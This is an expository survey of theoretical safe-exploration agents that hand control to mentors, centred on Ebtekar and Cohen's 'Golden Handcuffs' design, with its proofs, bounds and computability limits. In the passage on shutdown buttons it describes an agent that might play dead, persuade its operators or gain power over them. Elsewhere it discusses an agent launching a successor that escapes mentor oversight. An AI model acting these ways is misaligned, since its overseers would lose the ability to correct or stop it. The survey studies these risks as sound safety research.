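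Some mentor-guided learners are judged by reward but never observe it. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes one whose only feedback is what its mentor would do when asked. It assumes that similar situations call for similar actions. Its average reward, including any early disasters, provably approaches the mentor's but isn't guaranteed to exceed it. The paper cites a 2019 result by Vanessa Kosoy in which an agent can do better than its mentor and become optimal, if the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. That result requires a finite number of states and hypotheses. Ebtekar and Cohen also keep reward maximization, but make the agent cautious by changing which rewards it considers possible.

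## Pessimism through an enlarged reward range

Ebtekar and Cohen published the design of their "Golden Handcuffs" agent in April 2026. The agent only ever receives rewards between 0 and 1, but its world-models also allow a reward of −L, where L is a large number that the designers choose. The agent maximizes expected reward under the mixture $\xi$, as AIXI does. It needs no separate worst-case calculation, because even a small probability of −L can outweigh a plan's benefits.

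### A punishment that never comes

With rewards between 0 and 1, a world-model with a weight of 0.01 hardly affects a plan's expected value. If that model predicts a reward of −1,000 forever, it lowers the value by about 10.

In the earlier choice between a familiar and a novel action, the ruinous model had a weight of 0.08. Suppose that ruin now means a reward of −10 forever. The novel action's expected value is then at most 0.03. The familiar action's is at least 0.48, even if the unlisted models, which have a combined weight of 0.02, predict ruin for it too. An agent that maximizes expected reward therefore takes the familiar action. The pessimistic agent with β = 0.85 took the novel one because its plausible set excluded the ruinous model.

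The universal prior alone does not make the agent pessimistic. A program that gives a reward of 1 forever after some new event is about as short as one that gives −L forever, so both kinds of world get similar weight. The agent is cautious because a reward of 1 is at best slightly better than what it already gets, while −L is vastly worse. With L = 1,000, all the rewards the agent ever receives lie in the top 0.1% of the range it considers possible. Its situation resembles "golden handcuffs", benefits so generous that an employee can't afford to leave.

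Cohen and Hutter had already used a small version of this trick. In their setup, the designers never give a reward below $\varepsilon_r$, but the agent's world-models allow a reward of 0.

The agent soon learns that familiar actions don't lead to −L, since any model that predicts −L for them loses its weight when an ordinary reward arrives. But, as with the pessimistic agent's rival world, experience can't refute a model that predicts −L only after something that has never happened.

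### When a mentor takes over

The highest expected value of any policy under the mixture is $V_\xi^*(h_{<t})$. The agent has a list of mentors and hands control to one of them for either of two reasons.

The first is safety. A mentor acts whenever $V_\xi^*(h_{<t})\le-1$. True rewards are never negative, so the true value of every policy is at least 0, and a forecast of −1 or less is too low by at least 1. A Bayesian agent can't keep making such large errors, and Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the expected number of these handovers is finite.

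The second is exploration. At step $t$, the agent starts a stretch of mentor control with probability $\eta(t)$. It draws the mentor at random, and the stretch lasts $H(t)$ steps. The published schedules are

$$\eta(t)=t^{-1/3},\qquad H(t)=\frac{\ln t}{6(1-\gamma)}.$$

With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent has a 10% chance of starting a stretch at step 1,000, and the stretch lasts about 12 steps. At step one million, the chance is 1% and the stretch lasts about 23 steps. The rest of the time, the agent follows what Ebtekar and Cohen call the optimizing policy, which takes the action with the highest expected value.

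Because the schedules are fixed in advance, the agent doesn't have to sample from its beliefs or keep a list of policies its mentors might be following. But it keeps calling mentors on schedule even if it has nothing left to learn from them.

The optimizing policy also plans as if it would choose every future action itself, so the prospect of a handover doesn't affect its plans. Ebtekar and Cohen compare this to a proposal for making an agent accept a shutdown button, in which the agent acts only while the shutdown signal is off and plans as if the signal would stay off forever. The agent has no reason to guard the button, because it plans as if the button did nothing. But if it learns that its operators expect the button to work and would scrap the agent otherwise, it might plan to "play dead" whenever someone pressed the button. Playing dead loses reward, so the agent might try to persuade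 the operators or gain power over them beforehand. Ebtekar and Cohen expect, but don't prove, that their own agent would be more robust, because its own forecast triggers the handover and a mentor can then deal with whatever has gone wrong.

### Keeping up with the best mentor

The capability theorem compares the agent with the best of its mentors at every step. Let $\Delta_t$ be the shortfall at step $t$, the amount by which the best mentor's value in the true world exceeds the agent's, or 0 if the agent is ahead. The comparison includes all mentors that the agent draws with probability at least $\delta$ when it starts a stretch. If the true world has positive prior weight and never gives a negative reward, then

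$$\mathbb E\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Delta_t^2\ \le\ \frac{T^{2/3}\ln T}{4(1-\gamma)}+\Big(\frac{4(L+2)^2}{\delta^2}\ln\frac{1}{w(\mu)}+6(L+1)^2\Big)T^{2/3}+\dots,$$

where the omitted terms grow no faster than $T^{1/3}$. It follows that for every $\varepsilon>0$, the expected number of steps up to $T$ with a shortfall of at least $\varepsilon$ grows more slowly than $T^{2/3+\varepsilon}$. Ebtekar and Cohen describe this as sublinear regret. The shortfalls themselves, without squaring, could add up to more than that. The theorem implies a bound of order $T^{5/6}\sqrt{\ln T}$ on their sum, which is still small enough for the average shortfall to go to zero.

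As with the earlier agents, the proof starts from the fact that the agent rates its own plan at least as highly as any mentor's policy. It can fall short only if its forecasts are wrong or handovers interrupt its plan. The forecasts improve quickly. Over the agent's lifetime, the expected sum of squared errors in forecasting its actual behavior, measured in total variation distance, is at most $\ln(1/w(\mu))$.

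Errors about a mentor are harder to remove, because the agent observes a mentor's policy only when that mentor acts. If the agent draws a mentor with probability $\delta$, that mentor starts a stretch at step $t$ with probability $\delta\,\eta(t)$. The agent's error about the mentor can therefore be up to $1/(\delta\,\eta(t))$ times its error about its overall behavior. With a single mentor, this factor is 100 at step one million.

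If the agent explored with probability $t^{-a}$, the stretches would take up roughly $T^{1-a}$ steps, while the squared errors about the mentors could add up to about $T^{2a}$. A larger $a$ reduces the first quantity and increases the second. The schedule uses $a=1/3$ because both are then about $T^{2/3}$. The stretches have to get longer because the agent learns nothing from a stretch about what the mentor would do after it ends. With the published schedule, rewards beyond the end of a stretch have a total weight of at most $t^{-1/6}$.

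The constants are enormous if L is large. No shortfall can exceed 1, so the sum of the squares is at most $T$ even without the theorem. With a single mentor, a discount factor of 0.9, a weight of 0.5 for the true world and $L=2^{30}$ (about a billion), the theorem improves on this trivial bound only after about $10^{57}$ steps, and each doubling of L multiplies that number by 64. The agent may do far better than the theorem's bound, but the theorem doesn't show that it will.

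Cohen and Hutter had proved only results in the limit and explained that traps make regret bounds impossible in general worlds. Ebtekar and Cohen do not contradict this, because each shortfall compares the agent with a mentor who takes over from the history the agent has reached. In the two-door example, no mentor could do better than the agent once it is behind the bad door, so the shortfall is 0 from then on. The capability theorem therefore does not protect against traps, so the agent needs a separate safety guarantee.

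### How to tell a machine when to stop

The safety theorem relies on a measure of how novel a history is. *Plain stopping time and conditional complexities revisited* (Andreev, Posobin and Shen, 2017) explains the idea with directions for a driver on a long road. "Take the Nth exit" needs more bits as N grows, but "take the first exit after the first bridge" is short even if the bridge is very far away. "Take the last exit before the bridge" isn't allowed, because a driver at that exit can't yet know it is the last one.

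The stopping complexity of a history is the length in bits of the shortest program that reads the history from the beginning and halts exactly at its end, without looking further. If $U$ is a universal machine, which can run any program $p$, then

$$K_{\text{stop}}(h)=\min\{|p|:\ U\text{ with program }p\text{ halts exactly at the end of }h\}.$$

The stopping probability $M_{\text{stop}}(h)$ is the chance that the machine would stop at exactly $h$ if coin tosses had determined its program. It equals the sum of $2^{-|p|}$ over all programs $p$ that halt at $h$, so a 20-bit program contributes about one in a million. Along any history, the stopping probabilities add up to at most 1, so only finitely many moments can be novel to any given degree.

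Stopping complexity comes from *Universal probability-free prediction* (Vovk and Pavlovic, 2016), which draws on the philosopher Karl Popper's view that a law of nature must be open to refutation. The paper represents a law by the finite histories that would refute it. For example, the first press of a red button refutes the law "nobody ever presses the red button". A low stopping complexity means that the history has just broken a law with a short description.

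Let $E$ be any condition on histories that a program can check in finite time, and let $K(E)$ be the length of the shortest program that does so. Adding the shortest description of $n$ and a constant number of bits to this program gives one that halts at the $n$-th occurrence of $E$. The stopping complexity at that point is therefore at most $K(E)+K(n)$ plus a constant.

### A ruinous twin for every program

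The safety proof treats the universal prior as a machine running a random program. Coin tosses determine the bits on the program tape, so each program of $k$ bits has probability $2^{-k}$. The machine's output is what the agent expects from the world.

Some of these programs begin with a fixed set of instructions, $i$, that combines two other programs. The first, $p'$, generates observations and rewards like any other world-model. The second, $q$, reads the resulting history and may halt. The combined program outputs whatever $p'$ generates until $q$ halts, and then outputs a reward of −L forever.

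Every world-model has such twins, whose forecasts match its own until $q$ halts. The random program begins with $i$ with probability $2^{-|i|}$, and $q$ halts exactly at the end of the history with probability $M_{\text{stop}}(h_{<t})$. The observations so far can't count against these twins in particular, so the agent must still give them their share of its belief:

$$P_\xi\big(\text{reward }{-L}\text{ forever from now on}\mid h_{<t}\big)\ \ge\ 2^{-|i|}\,M_{\text{stop}}(h_{<t}).$$

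If this happens, the value is −L, and otherwise it is at most 1. Hence

$$V_\xi^*(h_{<t})\ \le\ 1-(L+1)\,2^{-|i|}\,M_{\text{stop}}(h_{<t}).$$

Once the stopping probability reaches $2^{|i|+1}/(L+1)$, the right-hand side is at most −1 and a mentor acts. For example, if $i$ takes 10 bits and the stopping probability is $2^{-20}$, the agent assigns permanent punishment a probability of at least one in a billion. An $L$ of $2^{31}$ is then large enough for the mentor to take over.

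The same calculation applies to the history plus an action the agent is considering. If that action would make the history too novel, the action's expected value is at most −1. The optimizing policy acts only if its best action is worth more than −1, so it never chooses such an action.

According to the theorem, enough novelty always leads the agent to hand control to a mentor, but the agent may also do so for other reasons, such as strong evidence that all its options are bad.

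### The first 37 occurrences

Ebtekar and Cohen translate the theorem into a statement about events. There is a constant $C$, which depends only on the universal machine and the way of encoding histories, such that if the optimizing policy causes the $n$-th occurrence of $E$, then

$$n\log_2^2(n+1)\ >\ L\cdot 2^{-K(E)-C}.$$

For the first occurrence, the left-hand side is 1. If $L$ is at least $2^{K(E)+C}$, the right-hand side is at least 1 too, and the inequality fails. The optimizing policy then never causes $E$ before a mentor has.

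A larger $L$ also covers repetitions. With $L=2^{30}$ and $K(E)+C=20$, the right-hand side is 1,024. The left-hand side is about 1,019 for $n=37$, which is too small, and about 1,061 for $n=38$. The optimizing policy therefore cannot cause any of the first 37 occurrences of $E$. If a mentor has pressed the red button fewer than 37 times, the agent won't press it.

By the theorem, a mentor also takes over right after a simple, new event that nobody chose. The mentor can then take precautions or shut the agent down. It has some time to do so, because "$E$ first happened $k$ steps ago" is also a simple condition that has never held before. If this condition adds about as much complexity as a $k$-th occurrence does, the mentor in the example keeps control for roughly 37 steps.

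If the mentors are short programs, $E$ can be the event that someone takes an action that no mentor would take. With a large enough L, the agent then never takes such an action. This resembles the pessimistic agent's corollary, "Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do", but it helps little if a mentor is human, because a program that checks what a particular person would never do might take billions of bits, and L would have to be 2 to the power of that number.

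### Compared with planning for the worst case

The pessimistic agent's precedent theorem allows a small probability of failure, which grows if the true world has little prior weight. The safety theorem for Golden Handcuffs has no such exception. In the earlier proof, the ruinous rival is a variant of the true world, so it can drop out of the plausible set if bad luck lowers the true world's weight. In the new proof, every world-model has ruinous twins, and it doesn't matter which model is true or how the weights have shifted. The result holds for every possible history, even if the true world isn't on the agent's list. (The capability theorem still requires that it is.)

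The new agent also adds up threats that the pessimistic agent treats separately. Suppose many world-models predict ruin from the same action, but each has too little weight to enter the plausible set. The pessimistic agent ignores them all, while the new agent counts them as much as a single model that predicts ruin and has their combined weight.

On the other hand, the new agent will accept a small enough risk. With L = 1,000, it prefers a novel action worth 0.9 to a familiar one worth 0.7 as long as the chance of permanent punishment is below about 0.02%. The pessimistic agent refuses the novel action if even one model in its plausible set predicts ruin, however little weight that model has.

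Each additional bit in an event's description halves the permissible $1-\beta$ in one design and doubles the necessary $L$ in the other. Ignoring $C$, an event that takes 20 bits to describe requires an $L$ of about a million, and one that takes 100 bits requires about $10^{30}$. Designers cannot calculate a sufficient $L$ or a sufficient $\beta$ for a real catastrophe.

### Good surprises, interrupted mentors and successors

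Like the pessimistic agent, this one avoids good events that are simple and new. To remedy this, Ebtekar and Cohen suggest using more powerful or adventurous mentors, if formal verification (mathematical proof that a program behaves as specified) can show that these mentors are safe. They say that only experiments can show whether some value of L makes the agent both safe and useful enough for real tasks.

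Verifying each mentor separately would not be enough, because a mentor that is safe when it does a whole job may not be safe when it acts for only a dozen steps at a time. With the published schedule, a surgeon acting as mentor might make an incision and lose control before closing it. The agent would then continue with its own plan, or another mentor might take over with a different operation in mind. The theorem only guarantees that the optimizing policy doesn't cause $E$ first, so it would still hold if an interrupted mentor led to a disaster.

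Ebtekar and Cohen's worry about successors is harder to address. To the agent, a program running on another computer is part of the world. If the agent wrote and started a reward maximizer without the enlarged reward range, the new program would have no incentive to avoid novelty and no rule for calling a mentor. The original agent might observe the program's first simple, unprecedented act and call a mentor, but the mentor would control only the original agent.

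This could happen without the agent aiming to escape its mentors. Its plans ignore handovers, so it calculates no gain from a successor that avoids them. It might still build one because a second program can do more work.

In principle, the theorem can cover starting a successor, as long as no mentor has done it and L is large enough. But the event is hard to define. "Someone starts this particular program" is easy to check, but the designers don't know in advance which program to name. The theorem doesn't apply to "someone starts a program that will eventually do harm", because no algorithm can decide this for all programs. A simpler condition, such as "someone starts a program that learns", may already hold for much of what the mentors do. Ebtekar and Cohen list mechanisms that prevent unsafe successors as future work.

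### Missing probability as the worst outcome

Ebtekar and Cohen deliberately add a terrible reward to the agent's beliefs, but the universal prior may already contain a milder form of pessimism. Some of its programs stop or get stuck in a loop and never produce another observation, and no algorithm can find and remove them all. AIXI's probabilities for the next observation can therefore add up to less than 1, which makes them a semimeasure instead of a true probability distribution. The agent's caution depends partly on how we interpret the missing probability.

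Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, studied agents whose probabilities for the next percept can sum to less than 1. They interpreted the shortfall as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying, and proved that a value-maximizing agent behaves exactly as if death led to a reward of 0 forever. With rewards between 0 and 1, an agent that knows the true world therefore avoids certain death. But if the designers shift the rewards to lie between −1 and 0, the same agent seeks death, because 0 is now the highest possible reward. If the probabilities always summed to 1, the shift would not change the agent's choices.

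Martin and colleagues also show that as AIXI survives, its estimated chance of dying on its actual course of action goes to zero, whatever the true risk. It may still consider death likely if it acted differently.

A second interpretation comes from Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They treat the missing probability as ignorance. When a program stops, it has failed to predict what comes next, and the world may well go on. The agent's beliefs then correspond to a whole set of complete probability distributions, each of which assigns the missing probability to possible continuations in a different way. To evaluate a policy, Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, a tool from the theory of imprecise probability. In this setting it equals the lowest expected utility under any distribution in the set:

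$$\text{value}=\min_{p}\ \mathbb E_p[u],$$

where $u$ is the utility of a history, such as its discounted sum of rewards. In effect, all the missing probability goes to the worst possible continuation.

If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst continuation is a reward of 0 forever, and the two interpretations give the same value. AIXI's usual definition can therefore be read as planning for the worst case in whatever its programs fail to predict.

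For other ranges of reward, the interpretations can lead to opposite choices. Wyeth and Hutter describe a world with two actions and rewards of 1 and 2. The first action always gives 1. The second gives 2 half of the time, and otherwise the history ends. The rewards at successive steps are weighted by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always taking the first action is worth 1. If the end of the history means death, always taking the second is worth 2/3. If it means ignorance, a pessimistic agent assumes a reward of 1 at every later step, which raises the second policy's value to 4/3. The pessimistic agent therefore chooses the second action, while an agent that interprets the end as death chooses the first.

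An agent's pessimism under this interpretation therefore depends on the lowest reward it considers possible. If that were −L, every program that stopped would count as predicting −L forever, and an agent like the Golden Handcuffs agent would become even more cautious. If missing probability instead counted as death with a reward of 0, such an agent would prefer death to any option where the chance of lasting punishment outweighed its other prospects. The safety theorem doesn't depend on either interpretation, because the ruinous programs in its proof actually output −L.

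Wyeth and Hutter doubt both interpretations. They know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to coincide with a chance of death, and they say that viewing it as ignorance does not by itself justify assuming the worst. An alternative that goes back to Solomonoff is to rescale the probabilities at every step so that they add up to 1. This ignores the programs that have stopped and removes the pessimism that came from them. The Choquet integral is technically convenient, though that doesn't show that pessimism is rational. Under suitable conditions on the utility function, a program can approximate the resulting value ever more closely from below, which is not generally possible for the death interpretation with negative rewards.

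Wyeth also sketched an argument for pessimism in the forum post *Take over my project*. It starts from the known result that an algorithm's average running time is of the same order as its worst-case running time if the inputs come from a universal distribution, which favors those with short descriptions. The worst input gets a substantial share of the probability because "the input of this length on which this algorithm is slowest" is itself a short description. By analogy, an agent whose plans come from a fixed algorithm should expect the universal prior to give substantial weight to worlds in which those plans turn out especially badly. Wyeth had notes that roughly proved a version of this for computable planners, but abandoned the project after working on it on and off for a few months, and wrote the post to find someone to finish it.

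## How quickly the questions become rare

A mentor is a practical safeguard only if the agent eventually needs little of the mentor's time. Each of the main designs has a proof that handovers become rare, but the proofs use different measures of rarity. The table converts each result into the average share of the first $N$ steps that a mentor must handle.

| Agent | Proven limit on questions | Mentor's average share of the first $N$ steps |
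|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic agent | The query probability goes to 0 | Goes to 0 at an unknown speed |
| Boxed agent | The squares of the query probabilities have an expected sum of at most $B_2$ | At most $\sqrt{B_2/N}$, counting episodes instead of steps |
| Imitator | The cubes of the query probabilities have an expected sum of at most $B_3$ | At most $\sqrt[3]{B_3/N}$ |
| Golden Handcuffs agent | At most $\frac{N^{2/3}\ln N}{4(1-\gamma)}$ expected steps of exploration, and at most $S$ expected safety handovers | At most $\frac{\ln N}{4(1-\gamma)N^{1/3}}+\frac{S}{N}$ |

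### Rare but never finished

Cohen and Hutter prove that the pessimistic agent's query probability goes to zero, but they don't prove how fast, so the result is of little use for planning. For example, a probability of $1/\ln(\ln t)$ goes to zero, but it is still 38% at step one million and 18% at step $10^{100}$.

A finite sum of squares is a stronger guarantee, but it still allows infinitely many questions. Suppose the boxed agent hands over episode $i$ with probability $p_i=i^{-0.6}$. The squares of these probabilities add up to about 5.6. The sum of the probabilities is about 626 over the first million episodes and 158,000 over the first trillion, and it grows without limit. Whenever the query probabilities add up to infinity, the agent asks infinitely often with probability 1, by a version of the Borel–Cantelli lemma.

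According to Cohen and colleagues, the limit on the squares "essentially" means that the query probability falls faster than $1/\sqrt i$. They need the word "essentially" because the probability can still peak at late episodes. Suppose it is $1/k$ at episode $2^k$ and zero at every other episode. The squares add up to about 1.6. But at episode $2^{20}$, about one million, the agent hands over with probability 5%, about 50 times $1/\sqrt i$. At episode $2^{40}$, about one trillion, the probability is 2.5%, about 26,000 times $1/\sqrt i$. The probability goes to zero, as it must, but it does not stay below 1% until after episode $2^{100}$.

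An operator who has seen no questions for a long time therefore cannot conclude that the agent will never ask again. A late burst of questions may even be a good sign, if the agent has just reached a situation where it can learn a lot from its mentor.

### How large the constants are

Suppose the boxed agent starts with 1,024 equally probable world-models and 1,024 equally probable mentor policies. The entropy of all the pairs is 20 bits, or about 14 nats, and the true world and the true mentor policy each have a prior weight of $2^{-10}$. If the constant $\eta$ is 1 and the agent measures information in nats, the bound on the sum of squares is

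$$\frac{\eta\,\mathrm{Ent}(w)}{w(\pi^h)\,w(\mu)}\approx 14\times2^{20}\approx 15\text{ million.}$$

This bound would allow the agent to hand over every one of its first 15 million episodes to the mentor. It guarantees an average of at most one handover per hundred episodes only after about 150 billion episodes, which would take 17 million years at one episode an hour.

The number is high because the bound has to hold for every pair, including the least favorable one. The agent expects the sum to be at most 14. Since all pairs are equally probable here, the agent's expectation is an average over the pairs, so at most 1% of them can have an expected sum above 1,400. A designer who thinks the true pair is typical can expect far fewer questions than the theorem allows.

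An initial period of demonstrations can also reduce the bound. In their paper on imitation, Cohen and colleagues explain why the benefit depends on when the false hypotheses make their mistakes. If half of the remaining hypotheses fail at each step, nine steps reduce 1,024 of them to two. Once both of the boxed agent's lists are this short, the bound on the remaining squares is below 6. If only one false hypothesis fails at each step, the same reduction takes 1,022 steps.

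The bound for the imitator is weaker because it limits the cubes of the query probabilities. In the earlier example with a bound of 960 million, it guarantees an average query rate of 1% only after about $10^{15}$ steps. Reducing α by a factor of ten makes the imitator safer, cutting the maximum chance that the mentor's true policy ever leaves the top set from 1% to 0.1%, but it also multiplies the bound on the cubes by 1,000. In the restaurant simulation, though, the imitator queried its mentor on only about 1.5% of all steps.

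### A schedule of exploration

The Golden Handcuffs agent explores on a schedule, so designers can calculate the mentors' workload without knowing the prior weight of the truth. At step one million, with a discount factor of 0.99, the agent acts for itself for about 100 steps on average. Mentors then take control for about 230 steps, so they lead about 70% of the time. The following shares come from the same calculation and exclude the safety handovers.

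| Step | Discount factor 0.9 | Discount factor 0.99 | Discount factor 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^6$ | 19% | 70% | 96% |
| $10^9$ | 3% | 26% | 78% |
| $10^{12}$ | 0.5% | 4% | 32% |

An agent that takes a thousand steps per second needs about 32 years to reach step $10^{12}$. Agents that care about the more distant future need more help because their mentors have to demonstrate longer courses of action.

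Ebtekar and Cohen correctly summarize that the share of time the agent spends exploring vanishes in the long run, but their summary doesn't show how long this takes. With a discount factor of 0.99, their upper limit on the number of exploratory steps is greater than the total number of steps until about step 100 million. Over the first trillion steps, the limit is about 7% of the total.

Designers could make the agent explore less often, but it would then learn more slowly what its mentors can do. If the probability of starting a stretch were ten times lower, mentors would lead only about 0.5% of steps near step $10^{12}$, but the part of the performance bound that covers errors about the mentors would be 100 times larger.

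### The price of covering more events

Exploration doesn't depend on L, the size of the punishment that the agent considers possible. The number of safety handovers does. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the expected number of steps at which the agent's forecast is low enough to trigger one is at most

$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\,\ln\frac1{w(\mu)}.$$

The factor L appears because the agent can act for itself only once it is certain enough that no punishment is coming, and a larger punishment requires more certainty.

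With a discount factor of 0.99 and a prior weight of $2^{-10}$ for the true world, the bound is about 693 times L. For $L=2^{20}$ that is about 730 million handovers, and for $L=2^{30}$ it is about 740 billion. Each additional bit in an event's description doubles the necessary L and therefore the bound. The prior weight of the true world matters much less. Lowering it from $2^{-10}$ to $2^{-1000}$ would make the bound only 100 times as large, whereas the bounds for the boxed agent and the imitator would become astronomically large.

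The bound is only an upper limit, but a larger $L$ does force the agent to defer more. Like the pessimistic agent, it must treat the arrival of each new step as a novel event. Suppose the description of "another step has arrived" and the constant in the safety theorem together take 10 bits. With $L=2^{30}$, a mentor must act on each of roughly the first 6,500 steps, and with $L=2^{40}$, on each of roughly the first 2.4 million. Each doubling of $L$ therefore makes this initial period about 1.8 times as long.

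For $L=2^{30}$, the expected number of safety handovers could thus be anywhere from several thousand to several hundred billion. The low end would be a modest training period, but the high end would leave mentors in control for most of the agent's first trillion steps. Nobody has measured where a real agent would fall in this range.

### Why the last question has no date

Limiting the expected number of safety handovers does not limit how late they can occur. A world-model can run a small program in the background, one operation per step, and end all reward when the program halts. Each program's halting is a new event with a short description, so if L is large enough, the agent has to call a mentor at that moment. For any given L, only finitely many programs are short enough to have this effect, but some may take an extremely long time to halt.

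Even a tiny program can run for a very long time before it halts. A Turing machine with five states and two symbols takes about 46 bits to describe and can run for 47,176,870 steps before halting. A machine with six states takes about 58 bits and can run for more than $10^{10^{10^{\cdots}}}$ steps, in a tower of fifteen tens. No computable function of a program's length can limit how long it runs before halting, because anyone who could calculate such a limit could solve the halting problem by running each program for that many steps. The designers therefore have no general formula for the date of the last safety handover. The same difficulty arises for the pessimistic agent as β approaches 1.

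This is also why finite-time bounds are so hard to prove for agents that consider every computable world. Ebtekar and Cohen point out that under a universal prior, an agent's confidence that all its future rewards will be non-negative can grow more slowly than any computable function. The proof for the pessimistic agent depends on the plausible world-models agreeing about the entire infinite future, so that agreement can take just as long to develop.

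Forecasts of the near future improve much faster. At each step, the agent assigns a probability to getting a negative reward (or no reward at all) exactly $s$ steps later. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if the true world never gives a negative reward, the expected sum of these probabilities over the agent's whole lifetime is at most $s\ln(1/w(\mu))$. For a prior weight $w(\mu) = 2^{-10}$ and $s = 100$, this bound is about 693. The same bound holds for any other event that never happens in the true world. Discounting lets Ebtekar and Cohen build their bounds from such short-range forecasts.

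In 2020, Cohen and Hutter knew of no finite-time performance bounds for general worlds, except bounds on an agent's errors in predicting the results of its own behavior. They said it was an open question what kind of optimality an agent can achieve in such worlds. Ebtekar and Cohen later filled part of this gap by comparing an agent with the best mentor.

### What stronger assumptions make possible

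Researchers can guarantee that the questions end if they assume more about the world. Cohen and colleagues review two earlier methods for learning to imitate a mentor in episodes of $T$ steps, with the world restarting after each episode. Syed and Schapire's 2010 method needs on the order of $T^3/\varepsilon$ demonstrated actions to reach an error rate of $\varepsilon$. In 2014, Judah and colleagues reduced this to about $T\log(T^3/\varepsilon)$ by choosing when to ask. For episodes of 100 steps and an error rate of 1%, ignoring constant factors, the first method needs 100 million demonstrated actions and the second about 1,800.

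After that many answers, the learner can run an episode by itself. But both methods assume that the mentor is nearly deterministic and that the learner can practice in identical copies of the same world. The second method also assumes a limit on how complicated the mentor's policy can be.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), Plaut, Zhu and Russell retain the possibility of permanent harm and look for conditions under which a learner can provably avoid irreparable mistakes. They object that most online learning theory assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that no single mistake is too harmful, which lets algorithms try everything and see what works. Their learner can instead ask a supervisor for help.

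Plaut and colleagues (2025) assume that similar situations call for similar actions, which can limit how many questions the learner needs to ask. Suppose two measurements describe every situation, and the designers divide their possible values into a grid of 10 by 10 cells. If each cell has an action that is safe everywhere in it, the learner needs at most 100 answers, one per cell, however long it runs. With six measurements it might need a million, but that number is still fixed and known to the designers in advance.

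An agent with a universal prior has no such grid. It never sees the same history twice, and it considers worlds in which a single early observation reverses the right action a million steps later. This slows its learning but protects it from relying on a misleading notion of similarity. For example, a learner whose grid ignored whether the red button was connected might press it when connected because its mentor had once pressed it disconnected in a drill.

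## Incomputability and the assumptions about the prior

Building a working agent from these theorems faces three obstacles. No program can compute the universal prior. Using a smaller class of world-models makes the calculations possible in principle, but they still take far too long. Even with unlimited computing power, most of the theorems hold only if the agent's prior gives positive weight to the true world and, in some designs, to the mentor's true policy.

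### Why no program can run AIXI

The probability that the universal prior gives to a history is the sum of the weights of all the programs that produce it. A computer can approximate this sum by running more and more programs for longer and longer, adding each program's weight when it produces the history. The total rises toward the right answer, but nobody can tell how close it is, because no algorithm can decide in every case whether a program that has produced nothing so far will finish or run forever.

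Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, prove that AIXI's policy is incomputable too. Suppose a program computed it. A slightly longer program could then compute a world that gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and 1 forever once it does anything else. This world would be on AIXI's list, say with a weight of 0.01. In this world AIXI gets only zeros and learns to expect them, so the value of its own plan eventually falls below 0.01. But the model of this world has predicted every reward correctly, so it still has a weight of at least 0.01, and according to it any other action would be worth 1. Any other action therefore has an expected value of at least 0.01, so AIXI would have to take a different action from the one the program computed, which contradicts the assumption that the program computes AIXI's policy.

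Some incomputable ideals can still guide practical research, but Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent must at least be limit computable to do so. A quantity is limit computable if a program can produce a sequence of answers that converges to it, even if nobody knows when an answer is close enough.

Hutter's original definition of AIXI for an infinite future fails this test for two reasons. If two actions have the same value, a finite calculation may never reveal the tie. The original formula also counts rewards only in futures that never end, so calculating an action's value requires determining whether a world-model will ever stop producing observations. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, one action gives a reward of 1 and then the world ends. The other gives a tiny reward and then the world continues forever with no further reward. An agent that knows this world and uses the original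 formula takes the tiny reward.

Leike and Hutter remove both problems by accepting any action whose value is within some ε of the best and counting each reward when it arrives. The resulting agent is limit computable. Leike also constructs a limit-computable agent based on BayesExp, so an agent can explore enough to be weakly asymptotically optimal and still be limit computable.

An ordinary program could find a near-optimal policy if the agent knew the true world, and that world was computable and never stopped. The incomputability comes from having to learn which of all computable worlds the agent is in.

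Limit computability is of little help to an agent that has to act now. The Golden Handcuffs agent calls a mentor when its best expected value falls to −1, and Ebtekar and Cohen point out that no program can decide whether this condition holds. An approximation that stops after an hour may not have found the programs that predict ruin. The agent could then overestimate the value of a novel action and take it without calling a mentor.

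### The cost of looking ahead

The pessimistic agent is computable if all its world-models run within fixed limits on time and memory. Cohen and Hutter's algorithm for the agent first finds the plausible set and then plans.

The algorithm cannot add up infinitely many weights, so it updates the models one at a time, in decreasing order of prior weight. Before rescaling, a model's updated weight is never greater than its prior weight, because no model can give the history a probability above 1. The algorithm can therefore stop once the remaining models have too little prior weight to matter.

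This may take a very long time. Suppose each observation includes the result of a fair coin toss. After 1,000 steps, even the true world gives the history a probability of only about $10^{-301}$, and the algorithm has to continue until the remaining models have a combined prior weight below that. If the $i$-th model has a weight proportional to $1/i^2$, the algorithm has to check more than $10^{300}$ models.

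Planning is even more expensive. The algorithm ignores rewards that are too distant to change a plan's value by more than some ε, which leaves it with a horizon of

$$k=\left\lceil\frac{\ln\varepsilon}{\ln\gamma}\right\rceil$$

steps. For a discount factor of 0.99 and an error of 0.01, that is 459 steps. With two actions, two observations and two rewards, each step can go in 8 different ways. The algorithm evaluates every possible sequence of steps, and there are $8^{459}\approx3\times10^{414}$ of them. A computer that evaluated $10^{18}$ sequences per second would need about $10^{389}$ years for a single decision. With a discount factor of 0.5, the agent would look only 7 steps ahead and evaluate about two million sequences, but such an agent hardly cares about the future.

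Practical planners instead sample a limited number of futures, as Mentee's did in the grid, and may miss the sequence of actions that leads to ruin. Leike and Hutter note that planning is undecidable in general when part of the world's state is hidden from the agent, even in worlds with finitely many states.

Cohen calls the pessimistic agent "definitely not tractable" in the forum post about it. Ebtekar and Cohen say that a version of their own agent with a limit on computing time would still be very slow.

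### Worlds that contain the agent

Limits on computing time make the assumption of prior support harder to satisfy. An agent that compares plans across all its world-models needs more time than any of those models, so its list may not include a world that contains a copy of the agent. The universal prior has the same problem, because it includes only worlds that a program can at least approximate, and AIXI is incomputable. Copies might appear in ordinary settings, such as a company that runs several copies of an agent that trade with each other. The agent's list may also lack the policy of a mentor who consults a copy before choosing an action.

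Meulemans and colleagues address this by having the agent predict its own actions as well as its observations. Each hypothesis describes a whole universe, including the agent's own policy. To get a list that contains such universes, they use reflective oracles, which Benja Fallenstein and colleagues introduced in 2015.

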